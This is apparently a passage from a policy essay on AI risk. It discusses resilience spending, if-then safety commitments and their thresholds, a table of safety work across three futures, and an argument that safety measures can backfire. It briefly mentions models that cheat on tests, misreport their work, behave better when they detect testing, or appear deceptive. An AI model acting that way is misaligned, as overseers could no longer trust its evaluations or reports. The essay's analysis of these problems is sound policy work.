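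Bernardi and colleagues divide the preparations into avoidance, defense and remedy. Against phishing, a company can keep its staff's contact details private, train employees to recognize fraudulent emails, and plant false documents so that a thief can't tell which are real. They apply these categories to a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers too, so they don't see adaptation as only for people who doubt advanced AI.

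Kapoor and Narayanan say governments spend so little on resilience because of how government ordinarily works. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Restrictions are also satisfying because they burden the companies that create the risk. When the two wrote in May, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on the audits and transparency rules that both sides support.

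Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* also points to this gap, contrasting detailed plans for building and aligning AI with the lack of discussion about preparing society for it. Some private money is coming. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, the OpenAI Foundation said it expected to spend significant resources on cybersecurity for organizations that can't afford it.

In their November 2026 essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan treat neither alignment nor nonproliferation as sufficient, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They chart views of AI on two axes, how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capability and its effects. They argue that many AI executives take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's harshest critics,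 who concentrate on slowing the technology down. People who defend existing institutions tend to take only the obstacles seriously.

Kapoor's group wants both speed and safety, and gives medicine as an example. If AI can find drugs quickly but trials take years, the group would look for ways to make trials faster without making them unsafe. It accepts that slowing change can provide valuable time, but opposes preserving the status quo for its own sake.

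The chart doesn't fit the *AI 2027* group very well, since they agreed in the joint essay that AI will spread gradually until strong AGI arrives. They disagree with Kapoor's group about how long the obstacles will last. The new organization plans to study part of that question by repeatedly testing whether AI can do open-ended AI research. If AI begins to succeed, Kapoor's group would have early warning that its view may be wrong, and governments would have a reason to reconsider the fourth group of policies.

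### Commitments that wait for a capability

People who can't agree on when a danger will arrive may still agree on what to do if it does. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the large AI safety funder Open Philanthropy, describes such agreements in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Under these commitments, if an AI model has a certain capability, its developer must have specified protections in place, and will delay deployment if necessary. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon until it has shown that users can't get that help. Karnofsky points out that nobody needs to believe the danger is imminent to adopt such a commitment.

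By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published policies of roughly this kind, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Legislators now use these policies as a reference, as *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes, so a badly written promise can end up in law.

If a skeptic about the ceiling is right, the dangerous capability never appears and the developer never needs the expensive protections. Two costs remain. Let $T$ be the cost of testing a model, $f$ the chance that the tests wrongly find the capability, and $D$ the cost of the resulting delay. The expected cost per model is

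$$T + fD$$

As a made-up example, if testing costs $5 million and has a 5% chance of a false alarm that causes a $500 million delay, the expected cost is $30 million, and only a sixth of that is for testing. A skeptic who hears that tests are cheap should therefore ask about false alarms.

A second round of tests helps a great deal. Companies' policies typically use two thresholds, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) explains. One identifies abilities that could enable extreme harm without further safeguards. The other determines whether a model with those abilities is safe enough to deploy or train further once safeguards are in place. Say a first alarm leads to $10 million of closer examination, which clears nine in ten of the harmless models. The expected cost then falls to

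$$5 + 0.05 \times (10 + 0.1 \times 500) = 8$$

or $8 million. For a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model, that is cheap insurance. For a university or a small open-source project it could be prohibitive, so the rule should exempt models that are clearly too weak to be dangerous.

Even if skeptics are right that AI is unreliable, a hacking tool that fails 99 times in 100 can still be dangerous. It may therefore trigger the protections, which would then be worth having.

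Badly set triggers are a more serious problem than the cost of tests. They can go off too late. A LessWrong post, *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, criticizes OpenAI's highest threshold for AI that improves itself. One of the threshold's two conditions is that AI progress runs at five times its usual speed for several months. The post estimates that by then the company would have made about three years' worth of ordinary progress. The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues calculated in the autumn of 2026 would fall far short of this condition.

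Triggers can also be too narrow. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, the Center for AI Policy objects that Meta's threshold applied only to a model with all the abilities an attack requires. A model with four of the five skills needed for an attack would stay below the threshold, even though a human expert may supply the fifth.

Companies can also make exceptions to their own safety policies. xAI's policy barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit didn't apply to coding models. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes this case and also criticizes Anthropic for changing a policy that had been the strongest in the industry. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes testing such promises by asking what triggers people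 would have written in 2020. They might have promised to pause if AI appeared deceptive or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done or nearly done these things, and the companies have not paused.

If-then commitments have a weakness as a compromise. A skeptic may accept one because the trigger seems remote, while a risk advocate may accept it because the response seems firm, but the company that made the commitment has a reason to reinterpret the trigger when it comes close. Outside evaluators would make that harder. They would need to be independent of risk advocates as well as the company, or skeptics would have reason to suspect that the test was designed for the model to fail.

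Some risk advocates reject triggers altogether. One objection in *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* is that relying on them means racing to the brink and hoping to stop in time. Setting a trigger well below the dangerous level would answer this objection, but harmless models would also set it off more often. The two sides can therefore agree to have triggers and still disagree about how early they should go off. Winter and Bullock propose building government capacity before writing most of the rules, which would at least give governments the skill to set the triggers.

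### Eight kinds of work in three futures

The ratings below are rough judgments of how much good each kind of work would do in each future, without regard to its cost.

| Kind of work | AI stays unreliable | AI is capable but slow to take effect | Transformative AI comes soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and monitoring systems in use | High | High | Medium |
| Keeping AI from running critical systems alone | High | High | High at first |
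| Audits, whistleblower protection and experts in government | Medium | High | High |
| Defenses against cyber and biological attacks | Medium | High | High against misuse, uncertain against superintelligence |
| Alignment research | Low to medium | Medium | Very high |
| If-then commitments | Low | Medium | High if the trigger is early enough |
| Open release of powerful models | Helpful | Mostly helpful | Possibly disastrous |
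| Strict limits on who can obtain powerful AI | Harmful | Mostly harmful | Possibly essential |

Testing and monitoring help most when people trust systems that fail, as hospitals did with Epic's first sepsis tool. In the second future, a company can also use tests to learn which tasks it can safely hand over to AI. The rating is lower in the third because some models already behave better when they detect signs of a test, and because testers may miss important problems in a system more capable than they are.

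Not letting AI run critical systems alone protects against stupid mistakes as well as misalignment. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects frequent "normal AI accidents". The term comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complicated, tightly connected systems will have some accidents however good their safety devices are. Jackson cites a survey in which only one in five companies had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. "High at first" reflects a disagreement in the joint essay, where the *AI 2027* side expects such controls to fail against a sufficiently capable system.

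Audits and government experts are somewhat less valuable if AI stays unreliable, because many failures come from ordinary software that a hospital or benefits office could check for itself. They are still useful in that case, since Britain's Home Office might not have canceled students' visas if someone on its staff had been able to assess the voice recognition. If transformative AI comes soon, audits and government experts may be the only way for outsiders to learn what is happening inside a company.

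Defenses against attacks work against people, whether or not they use AI. They may also work against an AI system, though a superintelligence might find a method that nobody had prepared for. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers screening of orders for synthetic DNA, disease monitoring, tracing the source of an attack and medical response. It uses Covid-19 to test existing monitoring systems, and much of what would have helped then would also help against a weapon designed with AI.

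Jackson adds a commercial reason for such defenses. A country that gains 100 from AI and loses 40 to accidents and attacks ends up behind one that gains 80 and loses 10. Jackson thinks this reason is strongest in the many futures between abundance and catastrophe, and that it gets stronger as accidents become larger or spread more easily.

Alignment research has the most uneven ratings of the first six. If AI stays unreliable, the research helps with models that cheat or misreport their work, but it does little for a benefits formula built on faulty records. If transformative AI comes soon, nearly everything may depend on alignment research, so even someone who gives that future a 10% chance may want to spend more on it than on work that is moderately useful in every column.

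The last two rows are close to opposites. Open models let small companies, researchers and defenders use AI without a large company's permission. That is good in the first future and mostly good in the second, although attackers get the models too. In those two futures, strict limits would deprive people of useful tools and concentrate power in a few companies. In the third future, each open release could put a system beyond anyone's control. Goodwill can't resolve this conflict, and a government's choice has to depend partly on how likely it thinks the third future is. It can start with the work in the first five rows without settling that question.

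### When safety work makes things worse

The table is based on the assumption that safety work does no harm, apart from limits on access. Some risk advocates doubt this because companies don't sell products that fail too often, so research that makes AI more reliable may bring a dangerous system to market.

For example, suppose a system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if deployed, but is so erratic that the company has only a 20% chance of deploying it. The overall risk is 2%. If safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe after deployment to 4% but makes the product attractive enough to raise the chance of deployment to 60%, the overall risk rises to 2.4%. But if the company was already 90% likely to deploy the system and the same research raises that to 95%, the overall risk falls from 9% to 3.8%. The second case looks more like 2026, when companies are already deploying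 agents that cheat in several percent of tests.

The objection is also stronger against some kinds of research than others. Methods that make a model more reliable help to sell it, so companies have good commercial reasons to pay for them. Charities and governments will usually add more by paying for methods that reveal failures, such as audits and incident reports, which can just as easily delay a sale.

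In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures may be harmful because they work. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will let her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break an ankle now than to let her fall from higher up.

Their argument about AI has four premises. The first is that a serious failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, will happen. The second is that the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be. The third is that safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. The fourth is that people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse. It follows that people shouldn't make AI safer.

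A simple model shows what this depends on. Let failures arrive at a rate of $\lambda$ a year, and let the damage from a failure start at $D$ and grow at a rate $g$. Let $s$ be the yearly rate at which people find a lasting solution, whether a reliable safety method or an agreement to stop. The expected damage from the first failure is

$$\frac{D\lambda}{\lambda+s-g}$$

as long as $\lambda+s$ is larger than $g$. If $s$ is zero and $g$ is 0.1, a safety measure that halves $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the expected damage from 1.25 to 1.67 times $D$. That is the climber's chalk. But if $s$ is 0.2, the same measure lowers the expected damage from 0.83 to 0.71 times $D$, because there is now a good chance that the solution comes before the failure. In this model, postponing failure helps whenever $s$ is larger than $g$.

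Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to think a lasting solution is unlikely. Safety depends on fallible people and equipment. Near-perfect safety also requires great precision, which damage does not. Even if safety and danger are evenly matched on average, safety will sometimes fall behind, and later lapses do more damage. These are good reasons to expect a low $s$, but they don't make it zero, and they apply less to an agreement to stop than to a technical solution. If $g$ is larger, the natural response is to slow the growth of AI's power. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences.

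Postponing the first failure might still be worthwhile if people learn more from a serious failure than from a minor one. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would apply to every later climb, and that people may learn too slowly. The break-ins of 2026 show that people can learn from a fairly small failure, since they killed nobody but still prompted Anthropic to improve its monitoring. But they didn't stop the leading companies from building more powerful models, and a worse failure might have.

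The argument has little force for someone who doubts that AI will become very capable. If AI's power levels off, so does the damage it can do, and $g$ falls to zero. Even a small chance of a lasting solution then makes postponement worthwhile. Cappelen and colleagues also exempt much ordinary safety work, such as sterilizing surgical instruments, because it doesn't make the next failure bigger. They accept measures that limit damage unless these encourage faster development. In their climbing analogy, handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because a climber can use them to slow her fall as well as to climb. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is more clearly acceptable, because it limits what an attacker can do and doesn't help anyone build a more powerful model.
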